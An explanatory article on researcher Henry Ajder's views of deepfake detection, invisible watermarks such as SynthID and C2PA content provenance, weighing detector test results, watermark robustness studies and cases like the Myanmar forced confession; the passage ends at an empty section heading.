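# Henry Ajder on deepfake detection and content provenance

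## Henry Ajder and the ways of telling real media from fake

Henry Ajder is a British researcher, adviser and broadcaster who has studied deepfakes since about 2018. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word appeared on Reddit in late 2017. Ajder told TechInformed (2024) that it originally meant only non-consensual pornography made with an open-source face-swapping tool. People now use it for much more, including cloned voices and fully generated images, and he does not think there is a neat, agreed definition.

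Ajder thinks that software that searches a finished file for traces of AI will never be fully reliable, and that the most promising technical answer is to attach a signed record of the file's origin to it. His career is relevant to both judgements, because he once worked for a company that built detection software and now advises the body that promotes these signed records.

Ajder trained in philosophy at Warwick and Cambridge and specialised in the philosophy of perception, he told the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* in December 2019. After researching the ethics of new technologies at Nesta, a London think tank, he became head of communications and research analysis at Deeptrace, a Dutch start-up that later became Sensity AI. He worked closely with the engineers who built its detectors but was not one of them. He and three co-authors wrote Deeptrace's 2019 report *The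 State of Deepfakes*, an early survey of the field, which found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted were pornographic. In 2022 he presented the BBC radio series *The Future Will be Synthesised*. He also founded Latent Space Advisory, which advises companies and governments on AI, and the World Economic Forum lists Adobe, Meta and the UK government among the organisations he advises.

### Four approaches

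Ajder usually sorts the technical answers to deepfakes into detection, watermarking and provenance. Teaching people to judge for themselves whether media is real is older than all three and needs no technology.

**Detection** means running a program that examines a finished file for traces of AI generation and returns a probability. Engineers train a neural network on many known deepfakes until it picks up patterns in the pixels or sound that people cannot see or hear. The program can score a file without cooperation from the forger or the platform, and without knowing which camera was used. According to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), banks and insurers use such tools against fraud, teachers use them to look for plagiarism, and amateur investigators use them to check images from social media.

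**Watermarking** happens earlier, when the media is generated. The company behind an AI generator places a signal in the pixels or sound wave that a matching reader can recognise later. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark of this kind. The method works only if the company chooses to add the mark and gives somebody access to the reader. A forger can avoid it by using a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

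**Provenance** is the record of where a file came from and how it changed afterwards. A camera or an editing program attaches a signed record to the file, and later programs add their changes to it. According to Fortune (2025), technology and media companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021. It publishes an open technical standard for these records, also called C2PA. Records that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials, and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), an Adobe-led body started in 2019, promotes them. Provenance takes more cooperation than any other method because camera makers and software companies have to write the records, platforms have to keep and display them, and viewers have to look at them.

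**Teaching the public** means training people to notice the mistakes that generators make, or to check a source before they believe it. This takes the viewer time, and looking for mistakes works only while generators still make them. However, Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained participants to recognise AI-generated faces, in some cases with "near-perfect accuracy".

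| Approach | What the person checking wants to know | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this file carry traces of AI? | Nobody besides the person running the detector |
| Watermarking | Did a generator that adds this mark make the file? | The company behind the generator |
| Provenance | Where did the file come from, and what has happened to it since? | Camera makers, software companies, platforms and viewers |
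| Teaching the public | Does this look, sound and smell right to me? | Viewers and their teachers |

The methods for telling real media from fake are probably best divided by whether they need cooperation. Watermarks and provenance records depend on someone acting in good faith when the file is made, while detection does not. People in the field often distinguish instead between spotting what is fake and marking what is real. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* treats the two as complementary. The Content Authenticity Initiative, in slides from February 2024, defines provenance as "proving what is real (as opposed to detecting what is false)". This distinction is useful but a little too simple, because provenance can also identify synthetic media. The same slide lists AI-generated content among the uses of provenance, and a Content Credential on an AI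 image tells the viewer that the image is synthetic, provided the toolmaker was honest enough to attach one.

Nor do companies have to choose. Gizmodo notes that Google's AI-generated images, video and music carry both a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials.

### How his emphasis moved

Speaking for Deeptrace in the December 2019 interview, Ajder described what the company was building as "an anti-virus for deepfakes". Its network learned to find "digital fingerprints" that manipulation leaves at pixel level. This part of the product was "purely digital forensics" and used no metadata (the descriptive data that travels with a file) or information about context. Ajder said such analysis would become increasingly important as deepfakes improved and the visible signs of manipulation disappeared.

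Ajder compared the problem to any struggle between attackers and defenders, in which the company would have to keep watching and adapting. He was also already sceptical about people's ability to spot fakes by eye. *Can Tech Save Us From Deepfakes?* (Amer, November 2019, revised July 2020) quotes him on what he called "folk detection", the popular tips for spotting a fake. One tip was to watch for blinking, because people in early deepfakes blinked too rarely. Ajder answered that this might still work for a video from January 2018 but would not in another one, two or five years, because developers would train such flaws out. He thought the tips were useful only with caution and alongside analytic methods.

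In 2019 Ajder applied that argument to people spotting fakes by eye and said little about detection software, but it applies to software too. A fingerprint in the pixels is a flaw in the generator's output, and a developer who learns of it can try to remove it, just as developers fixed the missing blinks. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar point in Amer's article, calling detection a cat-and-mouse game.

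By 2024 Ajder had doubts about automated detection too. In an undated interview from about the middle of that year, The Creative Process' *How is AI Changing Our Perception of Reality, Creativity & Human Connection?*, he said that detection "is always going to be, to some extent, unreliable". He described C2PA as something like a nutrition label for media and called it "the most promising approach because it's the most secure". C2PA relies on metadata, which Deeptrace's forensic tool had not used.

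Ajder criticizes AI detection more strongly on some occasions than on others. In a June 2024 interview with TechInformed, just before a security conference, he said only that no detection tool is right every time, and added that some companies do the job well for voice audio. He was harshest in *Keeping content real with Henry Ajder*, an episode of the marketing podcast The CMO Show released in November 2024. He called using AI to spot AI "somewhat of a losing proposition", and said that it was not particularly reliable at scale and that he did not think it ever would be. He called Content Credentials "the best solution we have".

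Ajder's positions in 2019 and 2024 are somewhat closer than they look. He had predicted that forensic analysis would matter more, not that it would be accurate, and a tool can become more necessary without being good enough. But an anti-virus program is designed for ordinary people to run on everything without supervision, and by November 2024 he had ruled out that use. On that point he changed his mind, or at least what he was willing to say in public.

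It is harder to say when. In December 2019 provenance was barely available as an alternative. The CAI published its white paper in August 2020, led by Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times, as one of the co-authors recorded in WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020). C2PA followed six months later. In 2021 Ajder seems to have focused on who could get the tools. That March, he and the writer Nina Schick warned in WIRED that easy-to-use apps were spreading and that people were already misusing them (*Deepfake apps are here and we can’t let them run amok*, available as Schick and Ajder, 2023). In October he told Angler (2021), in *Henry Ajder*, that "we need to make finding and accessing these tools as difficult as possible". This is a fifth kind of answer, which acts before a fake exists and favours neither detection nor provenance.

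In the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder on generative AI* (2023), Ajder agreed that creative competitions were unprepared to "reliably detect" AI-generated work. A photographer had just turned down a Sony World Photography Award because his winning picture was AI-generated. Ajder also argued that people should, depending on the context, have a "right to know" when AI has made a piece of content or shaped a decision. Both remarks are consistent with the position he took a year later, but neither fully states it, because he was discussing the readiness of competitions and the aims of regulation, and he did not mention C2PA.

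Ajder does not explain the change in any of these interviews. He comes closest when he tells TechInformed that he had worked in detection and was "familiar with the challenges of building detection that is robust over time", which may mean that his experience at Deeptrace taught him the limits of detection. He may also have just compared detection with an alternative that had not existed before, or his work with Adobe and the CAI may have drawn his attention to that alternative. He was advising Adobe by September 2023 and the CAI by mid-2024. It is unclear whether he came to favour provenance before or after taking those roles, which affects how much they should count against him.

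Little is on record from Ajder in 2025 and 2026. In a US public radio interview in July 2025, carried by GBH (2025), he discussed a Danish bill that would give people copyright over their own likeness so that they could demand the removal of deepfakes. He has also written for the World Economic Forum about what he calls the "perverse customer journey", a framework that sets out the steps bad actors take to misuse generative AI and where others can best intervene. Like his 2021 remarks, it addresses the whole path from tool to harm, and checking finished files is only one part of that. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*, online by August 2026, still calls him a CAI advisor. It covers his conversation with Renée DiResta, an expert on online manipulation, and gives her opinion of Content Credentials but not his. The November 2024 podcast therefore appears to be the latest dated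 source in which he ranked detection against provenance. There is no sign that he has withdrawn the ranking, and little evidence that he has tested it against newer tools.

### His interests

Ajder is open about advising the CAI, and he mentioned it to The Creative Process before comparing the approaches. He has close ties to Adobe, which leads the CAI. He advises Adobe separately, and he gave the November 2024 interview at an Adobe executive forum, to a podcast that Adobe supports. Adobe then promoted the episode on its website.

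He has also had ties to companies that make synthetic media. In November 2021 he was head of policy and partnerships at Metaphysic, according to Mattingly's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media Ethics Explained* (2021), and SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* lists Synthesia, which makes AI video, among the organisations he advises. Such companies have reason to like labels, which let honest synthetic media circulate without suspicion, whereas a ban or an aggressive filter would hurt them.

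Ajder stressed detection when he worked for a detection company and provenance when he advised a provenance body. That pattern is uncomfortable, but it isn't enough to discount both positions. The CAI does not require its advisers to disparage detection, and its own slides list detection alongside policy, education and provenance as "pillars" of its work. The computer scientist Hany Farid, who was also a CAI advisor in April 2025 (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2025), defends forensic detection. In GetReal's *Today's Fight Against Malicious Digital Media*, he praises the CAI's progress and then calls forensic techniques "critical". Farid, though, works for GetReal, which offers those techniques. He and Ajder differ on detection, and each man's position fits his other commitments.

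Ajder's claims are best weighed separately. He says detectors make mistakes, which outsiders can measure, and people with no evident stake in C2PA agree with him, so his interests hardly matter here. Mike Perkins of British University Vietnam, who has studied AI detectors, told The Star that no tool will ever be able to detect AI use with complete certainty. Ajder's stronger claim, that detection will never be reliable at scale, is a forecast he made to an Adobe audience, so it needs support from test results. His ranking of C2PA first deserves the most caution. He bases it on security, meaning how hard it is to tamper with a record unnoticed, but a secure record helps only where someone has attached one and a platform displays it. Ajder told The CMO Show that the standard would not change public attitudes if only a few organisations used it.

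## Why Ajder thinks automated detection is unreliable

### How a detector works

A detector is a program that classifies files as real or fake. Engineers train a neural network on files they know to be real or fake, and the network gives each file a score between 0 and 1. When a fake scores too low or a real file too high, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly. After many rounds, most fakes score high and most real files score low. Engineers usually don't specify what the network should look for, though some steer it towards particular flaws. According to Tech Monitor, early detectors concentrated on shading errors around the neck and hair. As forgers learned to blend these out, developers turned to reflections in the eyes and to tiny facial movements that indicate a pulse.

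Most tools show the score as a percentage, which mainly reflects how much the file resembles the fakes in the training set. A score of 90% can be read as a nine-in-ten chance that the file is fake only if the developer has checked the scores against similar files, with a similar share of fakes among them. Two WITNESS researchers noted for the Reuters Institute that most online tools do not publish enough about their training for a user to judge this. Somebody also has to choose the score above which a file counts as fake, and a lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real files.

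Researchers often evaluate detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Detectors are less accurate on new generators because each kind leaves its own traces. In February 2024 the WITNESS researchers tried a plug-in built to spot faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. It did well on those faces but labeled an image from Midjourney, which uses a newer method called diffusion, as probably a real person. A detector can also learn accidental differences between the real and fake files in its training set, such as picture quality, that have nothing to do with AI. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that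 attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

Compression causes detectors to miss fakes and to flag real files, because it removes fine detail, which may include traces of the generator, and adds distortions. The WITNESS researchers downloaded a fake robocall in President Biden's voice, and a detector rated it 74% likely to be fake. When they tested a recording they had made of the same call, the detector rated it highly likely to be real.

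The evidence on short clips is thinner. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) averaged some detectors' scores over 32 frames of each video. In a short clip those frames are nearly identical, so averaging probably corrects fewer mistakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee et al., 2025) found that some detectors could not process certain files because of limits on length or because too few frames showed a face. The WITNESS researchers got a famous Obama deepfake past a detector by cutting off the end and lowering the resolution, but they made both changes at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

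A forger can also attack the detector directly. Tech Monitor reports that in February 2021, researchers at UC San Diego fooled the top three detectors from a Facebook competition by adding patterns of interference to the pixels of fake videos.

### Ajder's objections

Ajder had doubts about detection software well before his 2024 interviews. In mid-2021 he discussed the Facebook competition with Tech Monitor. The best of some 35,000 entries had been only 65.18% accurate on unfamiliar material, which Ajder said was "just not robust enough to be deployed at scale". He added that detection "has a role" but is very hard to get right. He is not known to have advised Adobe until about two years later, so that work probably doesn't explain his doubts.

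In the same interview, he raised another problem that even a perfect detector would not solve. He was unsure how useful it would be to know that something was synthetically manipulated "when so much content is manipulated in some way". Phone cameras already use AI to adjust light and focus, so correctly detecting AI in a holiday photo would not show whether the holiday took place.

In mid-2024, Ajder told The Creative Process that detectors return a confidence score based on probabilistic reasoning, and that there are tens of them, which sometimes disagree. He said they had done "more harm than good" in the hands of everyday people, because people "trusted blindly" a system that was not robust. In June 2024, he also told TechInformed that it was hard to keep a detector robust over time.

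Detection tools give probabilistic scores, but this is a minor weakness, since doctors rely on probabilistic tests too. It matters mostly when someone treats a score as certain. Disagreement between tools is a bigger problem, because a user who doesn't know which tool to believe gains little from a second opinion, and a user who wants a particular answer can keep trying tools until one gives it.

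Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on detection, agrees with Ajder about robustness over time. He told Columbia Journalism Review in *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks new types of fake. This is an argument that detection needs constant, expensive maintenance, not that it must fail.

Ajder's point about blind trust has some experimental support. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a 2024 University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists used detectors to verify suspicious videos. They sometimes relied on the tools too much, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks had been inconclusive. People without journalists' training presumably do the same. But the experiment does not show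 that detectors do more harm than good, and Ajder did not say how he had compared the two.

Ajder's statements support the view that errors will persist and that detectors are a poor way to screen everything online, but not the stronger claim that detection can never keep pace with generation. Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram, came closer to that claim when he told Gizmodo, in *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*, that such tools will always be playing catch-up. Ajder said in mid-2024 that detection will always be unreliable "to some extent", which would remain true even if detectors improved faster than generators, as long as they still made some mistakes. He went further in November 2024 when he called detection a losing proposition, but even then his forecast was about use at scale.

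### The Myanmar confession

Ajder has worked on one case in which people took a real video for a deepfake. In March 2021, soon after the military seized power in Myanmar, the army-run channel Myawaddy TV broadcast a statement by Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had given silk, dollars and gold bars to the deposed leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, in return for support. KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?* describes an immediate outcry. Some viewers said the voice wasn't his, and one pointed out that only his mouth and eyes moved.

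Amateur investigators ran the video through an online detector, which rated it fake with over 90% certainty, according to WITNESS (2021), a human rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence and helped examine the case. The investigators "lacked any knowledge of how deepfake detection tools work" and had no expert to consult. Tech Monitor found that Deepware's detector rated the video a deepfake with 98% certainty, while Sensity, Ajder's former employer, classified it as not a deepfake.

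The forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted could not be sure at first. Sam Gregory, its programme director, then told Coconuts, in *Is this guy for real?*, that the video was more likely a real forced confession and that compression had caused the odd visual marks. In a later note for MediaCommons, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, he wrote without qualification that online tools had "erroneously" identified it as a deepfake. Ajder also told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that "people thought it was a deep fake and it wasn't". The public had good reason to distrust what the minister said, because his captors had forced him to say it, and was wrong only about how the military had produced the video.

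Ajder thinks such mistakes are hard to undo, because a correction never reaches or persuades everyone who saw the original claim. The wider danger is what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. Gregory thinks the Myanmar case fits this only partly, because the people who dismissed the video were already sceptical of the military and wanted the confession to be false, and were mostly not protecting themselves. He gives a Georgian case from the same year that seems closer to the usual meaning. Senior figures in the ruling party claimed that videos of the exiled former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, announcing his return on the eve of elections were deepfakes.

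A detector's false positive makes this kind of denial more persuasive because it supplies a number from an apparently neutral source. During the 2026 Iran war, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he had been killed or maimed. Social media users shared a result from the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and said this proved he was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed the video was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the detector.

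### False alarms at scale

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when a platform checks every file and few of them are fake. Suppose, in an example that is not Ajder's own, that users upload 1,000,000 files and 1% are fake. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both real and fake files would correctly flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 real files. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged files would be fake.

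The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Most uploads never become widely viewed, so his figure can't directly replace the 1%. Still, if half the files were fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures is probably closer to that situation than to the platform's. The detector could therefore be useful in a newsroom even if it would raise too many false alarms as a platform's automatic filter.

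The 95% is also generous. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI-generated videos of crisis events, with the detectors set to flag 5% of real videos. On average, they caught 6.0–7.5% of the fakes from open-source generators and 2.8–6.4% from closed commercial ones. At those rates, the imaginary platform would get 280 to 750 correct alarms alongside its 49,500 false ones. About 1% of the flagged files would be fake, roughly the same share as among all the platform's files.

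### What recent tests found

In early 2026, The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots, and The Star reprinted its report. Many of the tools identified a simple ChatGPT image of two people laughing as AI-generated, although ChatGPT did not. They did worse on an invented seaside port, possibly because developers had trained some of them mainly on faces. The tools were better at identifying real images than fake ones, but most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most also classified an altered picture of an arrested woman, which the White House had posted, as real.

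NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked at false positives more closely. In April and May 2026, Blachez and colleagues took 15 real photographs of the Iran war from credible sources and used AI to make two edited versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile to a picture of a ship. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest versions of five detection tools and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI.

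| Tool | Real photos wrongly flagged (of 15) | Lightly edited photos flagged (of 15) | Heavily altered photos caught (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | Conflicting figures published |

Together the tools wrongly flagged 13.33% of the real photographs. At least one tool disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images, which supports what Ajder said in 2024. The lightly edited photographs also illustrate his 2021 worry. Sightengine did not flag most of them and ScamAI flagged nearly all, but it isn't clear that either was wrong, because the companies have never agreed how much editing makes a photograph "AI". ScamAI, which advertises 95.3% detection accuracy, wrongly flagged 40% of the real photographs, though 15 war pictures are a small and difficult sample. ZeroGPT's chief executive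 said that conflict photographs often have the blur, contrast and unusual lighting that confuse detectors.

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, asked professional investigators to test six public tools without knowing which images were real. AI classifiers rarely flagged real images as fake but missed many fakes, much as the New York Times had found. Forensic analysis tools missed fewer fakes but flagged real images more often. The investigators themselves did better than all six tools.

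Academic researchers have run larger tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Chandra and colleagues used this material to test open-source detectors that had excelled on older test sets. The detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left many of them close to guessing. The 22 commercial models they tested, from seven companies, did better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy.

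People often submitted the files in this benchmark because they could not tell whether the files were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than ordinary uploads. But when the team could not trace the source of an audio clip, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which may inflate the scores of commercial audio tools.

Most later results are no better. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools beat free ones, but all had trouble, especially with video. In September 2026 Shykula and colleagues published a test with 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fake ones from seven recent generators. Nine detectors that had scored AUCs of 75.6–94.3% on an older collection scored 44.0–69.7% on these clips. They also compared two of the detectors on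 fakes from open-source and commercial generators, and both did much worse on the commercial ones. One scored 34.5% on those, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

All nine detectors behind these figures were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. The test is therefore much better evidence of how badly a detector's performance declines when nobody retrains it than of how well an up-to-date commercial product works.

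### The case for detection

Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on NewsGuard's real photographs, but this is weak evidence that detectors can avoid false accusations. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of real files would still get through 15 photographs without an error almost half the time. The two tools were also the worst at catching heavily altered images, so they may just be less likely to label any image fake. That could be the right choice for a public tool, given what happened in Myanmar, but users should know that a clean result is little evidence that an image is real.

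There is better evidence that detectors can regain lost accuracy. One simple open-source method originally scored 63% on the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that a reworked version reached 81%, just behind the best commercial tool at 82%. This counts against the claim that detection can never keep pace, though the fakes in the test were at least nine months old by then.

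Farid accepts that the tools are flawed but thinks people should use them anyway. "You lock your door when you leave," he told Gizmodo, although a lockpicker can still get in. He was talking about watermarks and other imperfect tools, but the argument applies to detectors as well. Lyu similarly wants to "raise the bar" so that a few clicks are no longer enough to fool millions of people. The lock comparison works well for missed fakes, since a detector that stops some forgeries is better than none. It works less well for false positives, because a detector can label genuine media as fake, and a bad lock doesn't normally do its owner any similar harm.

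Ajder makes a partial exception for voice audio. In TechInformed, he gave the example of Pindrop, a detection company that offers customers a $1 million warranty if its system fails and a scammer defrauds them. The warranty suggests that Pindrop is confident in its product but doesn't establish how accurate it is. Chandra and colleagues tested Pindrop's software, but their contracts required them to hide which score belonged to which company. The New York Times results support Ajder's exception. Seven of the tools it tested could check audio, and the best two, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised AI voices and music even after heavy alteration.

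Detection is also the only automated check for a file that carries no watermark or signed record. It works best on clear, well-lit footage of one person speaking to the camera, and WITNESS (2025) warns that such footage is the exception. The Myanmar confession was compressed and distorted, and it appeared only a month after C2PA was founded, so no signed record could have shown whether it was real. Viewers had only detectors, which contradicted each other, and WITNESS found that journalists and civil society groups had no quick way to reach a forensic expert.

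## Watermarks and public awareness, and their limits

A watermark makes detection less uncertain, because the company that generates an image also decides what the checking software should look for. But Ajder told The Creative Process in mid-2024 that watermarks also have "a robustness challenge", since compressing an image or a recording can weaken the mark. He gave no figures, but Google has since published detailed ones for images.

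### How an invisible watermark works

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that the system adds a watermark to a finished picture, so it works with any generator. An encoder slightly alters the image to add the watermark. A decoder can then score any image, and a high score means that the image probably contains the watermark.

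Google's engineers train the encoder and decoder together. They penalise the decoder when it misses the mark in a watermarked image f(x) and when it finds one in an untouched image x. The encoder could still succeed by stamping a huge logo on everything, so they require d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where d measures how different the two images look and ε is the largest difference they accept. They also apply random edits before the decoder sees an image, which favours patterns that survive cropping, rotation or compression. After training, they set the detection threshold by checking how often unmarked images exceed it.

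The mark can also hold a short message, called a payload. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and Google can use those bits to tell one partner's images from another's. But a longer message makes the mark less robust, and a stronger mark is easier to see.

A visible label avoids that last problem because it doesn't have to be hidden, and every viewer can see it without special software. But Gowal and colleagues consider visible marks ineffective now that AI can remove them automatically. An invisible mark leaves the picture looking normal, but viewers learn nothing from it until someone runs the right decoder.

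Google tested the watermark's invisibility on people because automatic measures of image quality missed obvious flaws. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could do little better than guess which was which. For the published comparison, outside raters gave 10,000 ratings per watermark on 1,000 AI-generated images, without seeing the marked and unmarked copies together. SynthID-O added fewer noticeable flaws than any rival watermark tested.

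### Compression, editing and deliberate removal

Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to test the kind of objection Ajder raises. They applied 30 common edits, including colour changes, added noise, overlaid text and rotations, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting for each. They set every decoder to wrongly detect a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest edits.

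| Watermark | Marks found, random strength | Marks found, harshest strength | Marks found, harshest combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM (Meta) | 90.62% | 83.37% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | about 89% | about 77% | about 31% |
| TrustMark, better of two versions (Adobe) | about 79% | about 69% | 21–22% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | about 70% | about 60% | 7–8% |

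Ajder's objection holds up well for most of these watermarks. All of them were almost perfectly readable in untouched images, but ordinary editing made many of them unreadable. His objection mostly fails for SynthID-O, at least for images. He also mentioned audio, which this experiment did not cover.

The test has an obvious weakness because Google chose the edits, ran the comparison and built the winner. The results are for the partner version, not the one Google uses on its own images. Google is more cautious in what it tells the public. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes no accuracy rate for the public checking site and reports that Google, in the site's FAQ, asks for the highest-quality copy available because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate.

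There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread on Reddit and X, and its SynthID watermark survived repeated screenshots. The fact-checking site Snopes used the watermark to establish that the picture was AI-generated. A single case can't show how often the watermark works, but repeated screenshots are the sort of careless damage Ajder had in mind.

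Editing a marked picture with another AI model is a harder test of the watermark than compressing the picture, because the model may redraw much of the image. Academic results conflict. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested eight watermarks with five AI editors, allowing roughly 1% false alarms. Seven of the watermarks remained readable in 98.6–100% of the edited images, and the eighth in 63–80%. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026), at most 42.6% of marks remained detectable after direct editing and further distortion, although a method designed to preserve the mark did far better. The two studies used different watermarks and editors, and neither result is for SynthID. They suggest that survival depends heavily on the combination of watermark and editor, so a high score on crops and filters doesn't show that a mark will survive AI editing.

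Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada have shown that they can remove invisible watermarks without knowing how a company made them. *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports a success rate of more than 50% across several AI models, including ones that use SynthID, but gives no separate figure for SynthID. The title claims too much. Watermarks are still of some use, because they survive some attacks and most people who share a picture never try to remove them. But a platform could not rely on them to stop a skilled forger.

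Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. They worry that attackers will forge watermarks as well as remove them. An attacker who put a false watermark on a genuine photograph could make real evidence look synthetic, which would give a guilty person an even better excuse than a detector's false alarm. To make this harder, Google ties each watermark to the content of its image, so that one copied from another picture should not work.

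Ajder was therefore right that watermarks can fail, and the careful engineering of one watermark has resolved only part of his objection. Compression, the example he gave, now looks like the weakest part of his objection.

### Which files a watermark reader can recognise

Coverage is probably the larger limitation, though Ajder did not mention it in that interview. A SynthID reader recognises only SynthID marks, which certain companies choose to add, so it misses AI-generated content that lacks them. Before OpenAI joined, the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, warned that an image from ChatGPT would not trigger the tool.

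Those companies now include OpenAI, Google's main rival. OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for its DALL-E 3 image generator but had not released one when Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper in October 2025. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI extended the mark to supported audio in July. In *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind also lists Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as partners and says Apple will join soon.

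Google's counts of marked material have risen quickly:

- Over 10 billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues in October 2025.
- Over 20 billion pieces of content, in Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.
- Over 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio, according to Rijo.
- Over 180 billion by October 2026, a Google figure reported in gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

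The units changed, so these numbers show the growth only roughly. They also don't measure what share of all synthetic media is marked, because nobody has an equally good count of unmarked files. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that the makers of many image tools have little incentive to adopt such measures.

A watermark decoder's usefulness depends heavily on the share of fakes that carry the mark. The imaginary platform described earlier has 1,000,000 uploads, 10,000 of them fake. If every fake carried a SynthID mark and the decoder performed as it did on the harshest edits, the platform would correctly flag 9,972 fakes and wrongly flag about 990 real files. About 91% of its alarms would be correct, against 16% for the detector in the earlier example. If only one fake in ten carried the mark, the platform would find about 1,000 fakes, miss about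 9,000, and still have the 990 false alarms, so half of the flagged files would be genuine. That proportion may be lower in practice, because Google could choose a stricter threshold than the one in its test and its FAQ describes false alarms as very rare, but no threshold would catch the 9,000 unmarked fakes.

The companies are fairly clear that a negative result is inconclusive. OpenAI's checking tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds neither a watermark nor a provenance record. Google opened its own checker to everyone in early October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Rijo, Google states on the site that it is "not a general AI detector" and that failing to find a mark does not entirely rule out AI. A positive result is much more informative, but it covers both generation and editing. A genuine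 photograph retouched with a participating tool may get the same result as an invented scene, which is close to Ajder's 2021 worry about how much ordinary content AI now alters.

The checking tools also have practical restrictions. Google's site limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. OpenAI's tool does not accept video. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that journalists have tried checking screenshots from videos instead.

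A chatbot can also give a confused answer about a watermark that works properly. Google's Gemini app combines a SynthID check with the model's own reasoning. In January, The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) found that Google's tool gave conflicting answers about whether Google's AI had altered a picture the White House posted of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) later found that Gemini had mixed up SynthID results within a single chat. Google told them on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and their tests appeared to confirm this. It isn't clear that both incidents had the same cause, but a user who sees only the chatbot's reply cannot easily tell whether the watermark or the chatbot is at fault.

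### Ajder's "digital Sherlock"

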